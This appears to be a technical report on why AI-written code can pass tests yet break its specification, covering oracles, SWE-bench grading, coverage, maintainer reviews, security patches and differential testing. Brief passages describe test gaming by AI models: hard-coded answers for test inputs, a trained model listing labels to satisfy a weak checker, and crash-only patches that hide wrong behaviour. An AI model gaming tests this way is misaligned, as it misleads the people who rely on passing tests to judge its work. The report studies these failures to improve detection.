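# Detecting AI-written code that passes its tests but diverges from its specification

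## Specifications, tests and what counts as divergence

Large language models write programs from requests in ordinary prose. People usually decide whether to accept a program by running a test suite, a fixed collection of inputs with a check on each result. If every check passes, they accept the program. But a suite contains a few inputs, or a few hundred, while the request normally covers infinitely many, so a program can pass every test and still do the wrong thing on an input that nobody tried.

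Methods for finding these remaining differences range from larger test suites to mathematical proof. They share a vocabulary that software-testing researchers mostly developed before language models could write code.

### What a specification is

A specification states what a program must do on every permitted input. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) defines it as a set and a relation. The set, called the precondition, contains the permitted inputs. The relation, called the postcondition, contains pairs (x, y) in which y is an acceptable output for x. For a square-root program, the precondition is the set of non-negative numbers, and the postcondition contains every pair in which y² is approximately x. A program P is correct if, for every x in the precondition, P stops and (x, P(x)) is in the postcondition.

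Meyer and Weber use a relation instead of a function because an input may have more than one acceptable output. For example, if a program must return a square root of its input, both 2 and −2 are acceptable outputs for 4.

The precondition matters in practice too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, examined 1.18 million test inputs from CodeContests, a large collection of programming-contest problems. They used checking programs written by a language model to compare each input with the limits in the problem statement. Only 67% of the inputs passed. A typical invalid input would be a graph with a cycle when the problem statement specifies a graph without cycles. A program can be correct whatever it does on such an input, so a failure there is not evidence against it.

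This definition fits programs that take an input, produce an output and stop. A stateful program, whose response depends on earlier calls or stored data, needs a wider definition in which the input is a whole sequence of calls.

### A small example

Suppose the specification is: remove duplicates from a list, keeping first occurrences in order. A model returns this program, the candidate:

```python
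def dedupe(items):
    kept = []
    for x in items:
        if not kept or x != kept[-1]:
            kept.append(x)
    return kept
```

The candidate should compare each item with every item already kept, but it compares it only with the last one. It returns the correct answer for all four lists in the test suite, which are [], [1,2,3], [1,1,2] and [3,3,3]. On [1,2,1], it returns [1,2,1] instead of [1,2].

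No list with fewer than three items reveals the mistake. An empty list gives an empty result, and a single item is always kept. In a list of two, the second item's only predecessor is also the last item kept, so comparing with the last kept item gives the same result as comparing with all of them. In a list of three, the results differ only when the first two items are different and the third repeats the first. Six of the 27 three-item lists drawn from the values 1, 2 and 3 fit this pattern.

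More generally, the candidate is correct whenever equal items are next to each other. This is true of every sorted list, and all four test inputs are sorted, so testing more sorted lists would not have revealed the divergence.

*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) calls the set of inputs that a program gets right its competence domain, and defines the program's reliability as the probability that a random permitted input is in that domain. The candidate's reliability is 21/27, or about 78%, when each of the 27 short lists is equally likely, but 100% when the lists are all sorted. A pass rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the inputs were chosen.

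The Python library iteration_utilities deliberately offers the candidate's behaviour as *unique_justseen*, which turns the string AAAABBBCCDAABBB into A, B, C, D, A, B. The same library's *unique_everseen* gives A, B, C, D. The candidate is therefore a correct program for a different specification, and nothing in its code looks broken.

### Oracles, false accepts and false rejects

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, its output, and an oracle for deciding whether the output is right. The oracle may be a stored answer, a reference program that people take to be correct, a property of the output, or a human or machine judge. A property can be very weak. Every correct answer in the example satisfies "the output contains no repeated item", but a program that always returns the empty list also satisfies it.

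Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict deserves only as much trust as its source. An oracle derived from existing code will catch later changes to that code but not a bug already in it. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, and just over half reach a verdict without a specification. Their ranking of sources is a conceptual argument, and they did not measure error rates, but they are right that an expected result has to be justified by the specification rather than by whichever program is at hand. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) adopts the same rule.

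A checker makes a false accept when it passes a wrong candidate and a false reject when it fails a correct one. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls these a "miss" and a "false alarm". The more common term "false positive" is best avoided here, because Wang and colleagues use it for wrong code that passes, while *CP-Agent* (2026) uses it for correct code that fails.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines this formally. It starts from a ground truth, an oracle that always gives the right answer, which nobody has except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, so it has no false accepts. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct according to the ground truth, so it has no false rejects. In general, no test oracle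 can be both.

A test suite can accept an incorrect program even when every oracle is correct. In the example, all four stored answers and each single verdict are right, but the suite as a whole commits a false accept because of the inputs it lacks. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) uses separate predicates for correctness on a single test and correctness on the specification. A correct program passes every test by definition, but passing every test guarantees that a program is correct only if the tests cover every permitted input.

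Making a test suite stricter can also make it reject correct code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on automatic graders, reports an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Of the samples that passed the original tests but failed an extended set, only about half turned out to be wrong when inspected.

### Matching a reference and meeting a specification

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same results on every permitted input. Meyer and Weber exclude inputs that violate the precondition from this comparison. A differentiating input is one on which the candidate and the reference program behave differently. For example, [1,2,1] is a differentiating input for the faulty candidate and a correct program.

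In the duplicate-removal example, every list has exactly one right answer. A program therefore conforms to the specification exactly when it is equivalent to a correct reference program, and one differentiating input is enough to show that it doesn't conform. Many specifications allow more than one right answer. Benabdelali and colleagues use one on the natural numbers that accepts any output between s² and s³ for the input s. Programs that compute s², s³, or the average of the two are all correct, but no two are equivalent. For the input 2, they return 4, 8 and 6. If a tester takes the squaring program as the reference, 2 becomes a differentiating input for the cubing program, although the cubing program has no fault.

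Ordinary programming tasks can also have more than one correct output. Tim Peters published a duplicate-removal function whose description allows the result in arbitrary order. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, where each task must come after the tasks it depends on. With n tasks there can be as many as n! valid orders, too many to store. A checker program avoids the need to store them by reading the input and the output and testing whether the specification allows that output for that input. CodeContests had no such checkers. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems that Wang and colleagues evaluated, its tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions, which they attribute to both the missing checkers and invalid test inputs.

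A reference program can also be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, describes three models that produced bit-identical currency figures that contradicted the reference. The reference contained a scale factor that the specification never defined. Running the reference through its own checker could not have revealed this, because a program's output always matches itself. The agreement among the three models exposed the problem, but according to the study, such agreement may equally indicate a fault in the data or the grading.

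### Why no method can settle every case

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers questions about what a program does, rather than how its text looks. No algorithm can answer such a question for all programs unless the answer is the same for every program.

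A perfect equivalence checker cannot exist because it would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can solve. For any program A and input i, we could write a program T that runs A on i, discards the result, and then correctly removes duplicates from the list T was given. T does exactly what the reference program does if A stops on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. Checking whether T is equivalent to the reference program would therefore determine whether A stops on i.

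The theorem still allows a proof that one particular program is correct, and for five lines of list code this is not hard. If both programs always stop, a computer that tries lists one after another will eventually reach a differentiating input if one exists, but if none exists, the search will run forever without confirming that the programs agree.

Every practical method is therefore limited. Testing checks only the chosen inputs. Bounded equivalence checking either proves that two programs agree on all inputs up to a fixed size or finds an input within that size on which they differ, typically with the help of an SMT solver (a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true). With a limit of two items, such a checker would correctly find that the faulty candidate agrees with the reference, but with a limit of three it would return a list like [1,2,1]. Other tools accept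 a wider range of programs but provide less certainty, because some offer a judgement instead of a proof and others sometimes neither prove nor refute equivalence.

### When the request leaves the answer open

So far the relation between inputs and acceptable outputs has been fixed. A request in prose may not fix it. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from a software-security company, gives a neat case, in which the request was to translate this C function into Python:

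```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 all translated the C function, which adds one to an integer, into the obvious Python function with the same single line. A C integer has a largest value, commonly 2,147,483,647, and adding one to it is undefined behaviour, so the result may wrap around, the program may crash, or anything else may happen. Python integers have no fixed maximum, so the translation returns 2,147,483,648.

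Trail of Bits presents this as a change of meaning that the models failed to notice. Whether it is a divergence depends on the specification. If the C author knew that n would never reach the limit, the largest value lies outside the precondition, and the Python function matches the C function on every permitted input. If the author had checked what one compiler does on overflow, and other code relies on that behavior, the Python function is wrong. As Trail of Bits points out, the C code doesn't show which case applies, and the request doesn't either. More testing would not help, because nobody could determine the expected output for the largest value.

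"Remove duplicates" on its own has the same defect. Common Lisp's *Remove-duplicates* drops an item if it occurs again later, so [1,2,1] becomes [2,1]. Richard Bird, a computer scientist at Oxford, discussed a function that keeps each item's first appearance, then slightly changed the task to ask for the result that comes first in dictionary order. This changes the result for [2,1,2] from [2,1] to [1,2].

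### Error, ambiguity and gaming

Candidates diverge for different reasons. An honest error is a plain mistake about a clear requirement. Ambiguity means that the request allowed more than one reading and the model picked one that the requester did not want. Test gaming means passing the tests by fitting or tampering with them instead of meeting the specification. Each of these can produce a program that passes the four tests above:

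| Candidate | Cause | Four tests | Output on [1,2,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each item with the last one kept | Honest error | All pass | [1,2,1] |
| Keeps last occurrences, after the bare request "remove duplicates" | Ambiguity | All pass | [2,1] |
| Holds stored answers for [1,1,2] and [3,3,3], returns any other list unchanged | Test gaming | All pass | [1,2,1] |

Honest errors are common. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that mistakes of meaning or logic are the functional bugs studies report most often, and some occur in code that passes its tests. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) examined generated checks that make a method raise an exception on bad input. Of the checks that passed the tests but were not equivalent to the developers' own, 63 to 65% were too lenient. *The Specification Spectrum* observes that the developer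 and the model can both forget the same edge case, and tests then easily miss the error.

Ambiguity is harder to count, because somebody has to decide what the specification required. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that a system has a single true oracle, since engineers may disagree about what behaviour is correct. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents write tests from specifications, has a workable procedure for tests that the reference program fails. An investigator who blames a contradiction in the specification must quote the misleading sentence and show the reference output that conflicts with it. An investigator who blames the test must quote either the sentence that the test misread or one that states what the reference does. If no sentence addresses the behaviour, the specification is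 considered silent. A fully formal specification would remove the doubt, but *The Specification Spectrum* says that writing one for a real application is often harder than writing the program.

A single set of results can also mix model errors with ambiguity in the specification. In *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (2026), a model wrote data-analysis code under three conditions, with 30 runs each. The code passed its tests in 22, 29 and 30 runs but never matched a hidden reference. Judged against that reference, every pass was a false accept. However, the model can hardly be blamed for missing conventions it was not told about. Aliases and numeric precision account for 18 of the mismatches, and the study classes only 11 mismatches as concerning requirements that a reader could infer from the prompt.

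Test gaming matters in large part because training rewards models for passing automatic checks. *Checking the Checkers* cites a benchmark in which models were supposed to find a general rule behind labelled examples, but the checker tested only the predicted labels. After training, one model listed the labels one by one, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

In the table, the honest mistake and the stored answers give the same output on [1,2,1], so an investigator cannot tell from the failing input alone which of the two has happened. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* had the same difficulty in its own audit, which found two defects in its checkers that had let incorrect work through but could not establish whether the agents had meant to exploit them.

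## How test-based grading works and what it misses

Most published scores for code-writing models come from graders that run tests. These graders usually follow the design of SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 that draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have already resolved, and the pull request (the code change) that resolved it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It returns a patch (a set of edits to that code), called the candidate.

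### From patch to verdict

The grader then goes through six steps:

1. It starts a sandbox, an isolated copy of the old code with the libraries the project needs, and applies the candidate's edits.
2. It adds the tests from the developers' pull request, which the model has not seen.
3. It runs the fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fixed version.
4. It runs the pass-to-pass tests, which pass on both versions. These are regression tests, meant to catch a patch that breaks something else.
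5. It reads the text that the test runner prints and records a pass or a fail for each named test.
6. It marks the task as resolved if every test in both groups passed, and as failed otherwise.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two groups of tests and the rule that every test in both must pass.

Suppose, for example, that the old version of the duplicate-removal function returns every list unchanged, and a user files an issue because it leaves both 1s in [1,1,2]. Of the four tests in the suite, those for [1,1,2] and [3,3,3] fail on the old version, so they are the fail-to-pass tests. The tests for [] and [1,2,3] already pass. The faulty candidate, which compares each item only with the last one kept, passes all four, so the grader reports the issue as resolved.

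The verdict is either pass or fail, so a patch that handles nine cases in ten scores the same as an empty one. A missing library or a timeout also produces a fail, so the score alone is not enough to tell whether the patch was wrong.

### The odds of missing a fault

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random, and p is the probability that one input hits the fault. A single test misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n tests all miss it with probability

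(1 − p)ⁿ

There are a billion lists of three items with values from 0 to 999. The faulty candidate fails on lists of the form a, b, a, where a and b differ. There are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 of these, so the probability p that a random test exposes the fault is about 0.001. The chance that 100 random tests all miss the fault is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Reducing that chance to 0.05 takes about 3,000 tests.

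Choosing better inputs is much more efficient than adding more. If the values run only from 1 to 3, the chance p that one test exposes the mistake is 6/27, and ten tests all miss it with probability 0.08. A random list of 50 items with values from 0 to 999 will usually contain some value twice with other items in between, so one such list exposes the mistake about 70% of the time. Sorted lists never expose it, because they put equal values next to each other.

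The formula assumes that the oracle flags every wrong output. If it flags only a fraction q of them, the probability of a miss becomes (1 − pq)ⁿ. With p = 0.3, ten tests miss the fault 3% of the time if the oracle is perfect, and 86% of the time if it flags only one wrong output in twenty.

Developers pick test inputs they expect to matter rather than drawing them at random. Those inputs may hit a given fault far more often than random ones would, or never, so the formula can't predict how often SWE-bench is wrong.

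### Coverage as a stand-in

Testers can't know p before they find the fault, so they measure coverage or use mutation testing instead. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that the tests exercise, counting the true and false sides of each *if* separately. Mutation testing makes small changes to the program, called mutants, and counts how many of them change the result of at least one test.

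None of these guarantees much about the duplicate-removal candidate. The single list [1,1,2] executes every statement and both branches of the *if*, so one test gives complete coverage. Mutation testing is stricter. A mutant that compares each item with the first one kept, instead of the last, survives all four tests. The list [1,2,1] would expose both this mutant and the candidate's own mistake, but [1,2,2] would expose only the mutant, because the candidate handles that list correctly. A tester who added [1,2,2] would improve the mutation score without finding the fault.

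Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often this happens with AI-written code. They had five language models write 233,300 Python programs for four benchmarks, using both the original task descriptions and deliberately damaged ones. Of these programs, 73,785 behaved differently from the benchmark's reference program on at least one input. The researchers dropped every fault that at least a quarter of their tests triggered, then kept the hardest remaining one for each model and task, which left 6,066 faults.

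They then built each test suite by drawing tests at random from a pool that a language model had written. They kept a test only if it raised coverage, and stopped when the suite matched the coverage of the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each fault and each measure. A suite "triggers" a fault if it contains a differentiating input, and "detects" the fault only if the test's own check flags the wrong output.

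Suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults on average, those for branch coverage 38.9%, and those for mutation testing 32.2%. The abstract ranks mutation testing slightly ahead, but these averages put branch coverage first for triggering. Detection was only about 1 to 2% for all three because of the oracles. A model that writes tests while looking at faulty code tends to record what the code does as the expected result. Mughal and Bilal described this danger for any oracle derived from existing code.

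To improve detection, Hamidi and colleagues hid the faulty program from the model and had it write new checks from the task description alone, for inputs already known to trigger the fault. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%, but only the mutation-based suites improved. The explanation given for why the other two did not improve is that the new checks leave the inputs unchanged. This is unconvincing because detection depends on the checks.

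These rates describe hard faults, which the researchers selected. In the full set of 73,785, the median fault showed up on about a third of the tests, and ten tests drawn at random would all miss such a fault less than 2% of the time. Ordinary testing would remove most faults like that, so the faults left in a program that has passed its suite are disproportionately hard ones. This makes the selection less artificial than it looks. Some of the 6,066 may also reflect ambiguity rather than error, since part of the code came from damaged descriptions.

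### What maintainers say about passing patches

One way to estimate false accepts is to have a project's maintainers review patches that pass its tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. These are three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had screened. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of these tasks and decided whether they would merge each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The patches came from five models, the oldest a Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

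Maintainers disagree with each other and change their minds, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They approved 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model whose patches got 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

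That is not the same as saying that half of them were wrong. Maintainers had to give a main reason for each rejection, and METR distinguished three:

- a failure of core functionality, where the patch does not fix the issue or has bugs;
- damage to other code;
- poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that the project does not use.

Of the reasons for rejection, this report counts only functional failures and damage to other code as divergences from a specification, because a clumsy patch can still be correct on every input. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers flagged more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, the problems shifted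 towards code quality alone. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

The 24 points probably overstate the number of functional false accepts, because they include style problems. The maintainers could also have missed some false accepts, because they read the patches without running the project's tests or automatic style checks, and a reader can easily overlook a fault that execution would reveal. PatchDiff avoids that weakness by running the AI patch and the human patch on the same inputs.

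METR also tried a softer criterion, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This is not demanding, since about 85% of the human patches met an 80% mark. The models still scored roughly half of what the automatic grader gave them.

The difference looks larger when expressed as a time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. The Decoder reports that METR estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes by the automatic grader and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers these estimates less stable, because the tasks cover a narrow range of durations and it had to extrapolate the 50% point.

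The study is better evidence about the grader than about what current systems can do. The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise, and METR does not claim that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. Much stronger models have also come out since.

### Security patches that only stop the crash

Vulnerability repair gives a cleaner comparison because a second set of tests replaces the reviewer's judgement. A memory-safety bug report typically includes a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash. Many benchmarks accept a patch if this input no longer crashes the program, sometimes also requiring the project's existing tests to pass.

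Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 historical bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. Their grader builds the patched program, runs the crashing input ten times in case the crash is intermittent, runs the project's existing regression tests, and finally runs the tests that the maintainers added when they fixed the bug. They gave the same task to three Claude models, with one run each:

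| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

With Opus 4.7, 33 of the 101 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The existing regression tests barely helped identify these 33, because nearly every patch passed them.

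A bug in PHP's *range()* function, which produces a sequence of values between two endpoints, shows what such a patch can look like. The function sometimes treated inputs of mixed types as strings, and *range(9.9, [])* crashed it. The developers corrected the type check. A more defensive patch would add a check where the crash occurs and raise an error if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. However, PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeric string, as in *range(9.9, '0')*, and the defensive patch rejects this call. The developers' new test checks the exact output of this call.

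Le and colleagues also tested whether Sonnet 4.0 did better on the 62 Go bugs when it could see the short program that triggers each crash. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Some of the 33 may be correct patches. Maintainers write tests for their own fix, and some of those tests may require details that another correct fix would not have. Le and colleagues accept this, and treat a pass as evidence that a patch matches the maintainers' intent, not as proof that it is correct.

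*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with stronger checks on 213 C and C++ tasks. It generated further crashing inputs for each vulnerability, and compared the patched program with a carefully vetted reference patch on harmless inputs and on the project's unit tests. The best three of the 11 agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75 and 82% when patches were tested on several crashing inputs, and to about half when the patched program also had to preserve normal behaviour. Averaged over all 11 agents, checking only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

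They chose tasks in which the real fault lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, which makes superficial fixes especially likely to fail. The factor of 1.83 should therefore not be applied to vulnerabilities in general. They explain the choice with an example from an older benchmark. In mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, a compiler translates a program into instructions that a virtual machine executes. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into an array. A wrong constant made it skip this step in one case, so the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as an array and read invalid memory. The developers fixed the bug in the compiler.

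An AI agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the crash. But if the first argument is itself an array, the check succeeds, and the program continues with the wrong arguments and gives no warning. A grader that checks only for crashes would count this patch as a repair.

### Correct patches that fail

Test-based grading can also reject correct code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks (about 82), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have such problems.

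In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details that a correct solution does not need. For instance, one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add type hints to generated diagrams. The developers' solution added a function called *get_annotation*, and their test file imports it by name. The task description does not include this name, so a solution that does the same work in a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs.

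Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features that the description left out. For example, a pull request in sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues in one function. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them, but its tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

Training data can hide such defects. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called *edit_only*, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that had not learned about it could write equally good code and still fail the tests.

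METR found far fewer false rejects. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the grader had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to have bad tests and METR's check was small. They also measured different things, since a defective test can reject a correct patch, but other patches it rejects may still be wrong.

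A human-written reference can also contradict the description. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a function from jansson, a library for the JSON data format. Its description says it returns 0 when the input is not a JSON object, but the developers' code returned −1. Three models followed the description and returned 0. A test based on the developers' code would have failed their programs for this, although none of the three compiled anyway.

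Some false rejects come from the grading software. Le and colleagues describe a correct fix to Fiber, a web framework for Go, in which the agent also updated an existing test. The maintainers had changed the same test, and their change, which the grader applies as a text edit, no longer fitted the file. The grader recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run, and the researchers now restore the affected test files before inserting the new tests.

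OpenAI's February audit recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. In July 2026, after a similar audit of its 731 public tasks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Many of the defects were again overly strict tests or requirements missing from the description, but some tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The agents named this as the main defect in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

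The best reported score on those 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes may be false accepts from thin tests. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement correctly or remembered the original fix, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

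## Finding differentiating inputs by running two programs

A reference program gives an answer for every permitted input, whereas a stored answer covers only one. A tester who has a reference program can generate thousands of inputs, run it and the program under test on each, and look for differences. Software testers call this differential testing. William McKeeman described it in *Differential Testing for Software*, and researchers used it on C compilers and JavaScript engines before anyone applied it to AI-written code.

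### The procedure

1. Generate a permitted input.
2. Run the candidate and the reference program on separate copies of it, with a time limit.
3. Normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that the specification allows.
4. Compare them. If they agree, go back to step 1 until the time runs out.
5. If they differ, shrink the input: remove parts of it for as long as the difference remains.
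6. Use the specification to decide which program is wrong.

Take the duplicate-removal candidate that checks only the last item kept, and suppose the generator produces [4,1,1,5,4,2]. The reference returns [4,1,5,2] and the candidate returns [4,1,5,4,2]. A simple shrinker then tries removing one item at a time:

| Shorter input | Candidate | Reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,1,5,4,2] | [1,5,4,2] | [1,5,4,2] | Put the 4 back |
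| [4,1,5,4,2] | [4,1,5,4,2] | [4,1,5,2] | Keep the shorter list |
| [4,5,4,2] | [4,5,4,2] | [4,5,2] | Keep the shorter list |
| [4,4,2] | [4,2] | [4,2] | Put the 5 back |
| [4,5,2] | [4,5,2] | [4,5,2] | Put the 4 back |
| [4,5,4] | [4,5,4] | [4,5] | Keep the shorter list |

Replacing every 4 with 1 and the 5 with 2 gives [1,2,1]. The list can't be made any shorter, because the two programs agree on all lists with fewer than three items. With other faults, a shrinker that removes one item at a time can stop before it reaches the smallest case. The shrinker also has to check that each shorter input is still permitted.

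The last step is easy here because the specification requires each item to appear once, so [1,2,1] is wrong whatever the reference returns. If the specification said only "remove duplicates", it would be unclear whether a candidate that returned [2,1] was wrong.

If the specification allows any order, the tester should normalise both outputs by sorting them before comparing them. Converting them to sets would also remove duplicates, so [1,2,1] and [1,2] would count as equal and the tester would miss the fault. The tester also has to decide what counts as output. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a differential tester for Python and Java that compares return values or printed text, and treats two failing programs as agreeing. A candidate that returned the right value but also overwrote a file would pass this comparison.

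### Where the inputs come from

The simplest generator draws inputs at random. This is fast and works well when nearly any input is permitted, as in duplicate removal, but it works badly when permitted inputs are rare. Binary search, for example, needs a sorted list, and ten different numbers drawn in random order are sorted only about once in 3.6 million draws.

A mutation-based generator makes small changes to valid inputs, called seeds. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used changes that depend on the data type. Their generator raises or lowers an integer by one. In a list, it removes or repeats an item, or inserts or substitutes a mutated one. Every valid result becomes a new seed. Two changes to the last item of [1,2,3] give [1,2,2] and then [1,2,1], which exposes the fault. The results tend to resemble their seeds, so the generator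 may take a long time to find a fault that needs a very different kind of input.

Coverage-guided generators also mutate seeds, but they favour inputs that execute code no earlier input reached. If a fault lies behind three nested conditions, an input that satisfies the first becomes a seed, so the search can satisfy the conditions one at a time. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) points out that without this feedback, differential testing may repeatedly run the same paths and miss faults in rarely executed code. Dristi and Dwyer's tool measures coverage in both programs, which helps when the candidate omits a special case, because only the reference contains a branch for it.

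Coverage doesn't help find the duplicate-removal fault. Once the generator has tried [1,1,2], the list [1,2,1] reaches no new code, so the generator can only find that list through a chance mutation.

A language model can read the specification and the programs, then propose inputs that meet complicated conditions, such as being a palindrome, or target a likely mistake. Proposing an input this way takes more time and compute than mutating an existing one, so Liu and colleagues used ChatGPT only to write the seed inputs. In DIFUZZI, a model instead writes an input generator once for each reference program. For binary search, the generator produces sorted lists of distinct integers and takes the target either from the list or from elsewhere, so that some searches succeed and others fail.

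DIFUZZI checks that this generator compiles, that it handles 100 random byte strings without an error, and that the reference program finishes normally on the resulting inputs. The last check is a weak test of whether an input is permitted, because a program can also finish normally on an input that violates its precondition, as binary search does on an unsorted list. Whether the inputs are valid therefore depends largely on whether the model understood the precondition.

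Dristi and Dwyer tested the tool on 500 pairs of programs, with up to 1,000 inputs per pair. Half of the candidates were copies of the reference with one small edit, and the tool detected every edited copy that behaved differently. The other half were separately written solutions, and the tool detected 92% of those that behaved differently. Kimi K2.5, the best of three language models that judged the code without running it, detected 82%. Of the inputs it gave as evidence, 14% produced no difference when the programs were run.

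The tool missed the remaining 8% even though its inputs covered, on average, 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones. These detection rates include only pairs that differed on the benchmarks' own tests, so they would leave out any pair whose differences those tests missed.

An SMT solver can also compute a differentiating input from the code itself, which is the basis of bounded equivalence checking.

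### How generated inputs lowered published scores

In 2023, the standard benchmark for code-writing models was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to extend it. For each task, ChatGPT read the reference program and proposed about 30 inputs, and mutating these inputs added about 1,000 more. For 83 tasks, the researchers also wrote code to filter out inputs that violated the precondition. The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per task.

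GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the extended tests, HumanEval+. It wrote one program per task, so the extended tests rejected 20 of the 145 programs that the original tests had accepted, or about one in seven. The ranking also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT had tied at 73.2%, ahead of Phind-CodeLlama at 71.3%. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama scored 67.1%, WizardCoder-CodeLlama 64.6% and ChatGPT 63.4%.

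One of ChatGPT's faulty programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. Python lists some small sets of small integers in increasing order, and the original tests produced such sets. But when both lists are [6,8,1], the program returns 8 first in the standard version of Python.

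The comparison also exposed faults in the references. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to all the tasks, compared them with HumanEval's, and found 18 defective references, or 11%. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One reference was supposed to check dates. To reject day 31 in the four 30-day months, it used the condition

```python
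month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python groups the *and* before the *or*, so this rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December 1999. A correct candidate would have differed from this reference, and a tester who trusted the reference would have blamed the candidate.

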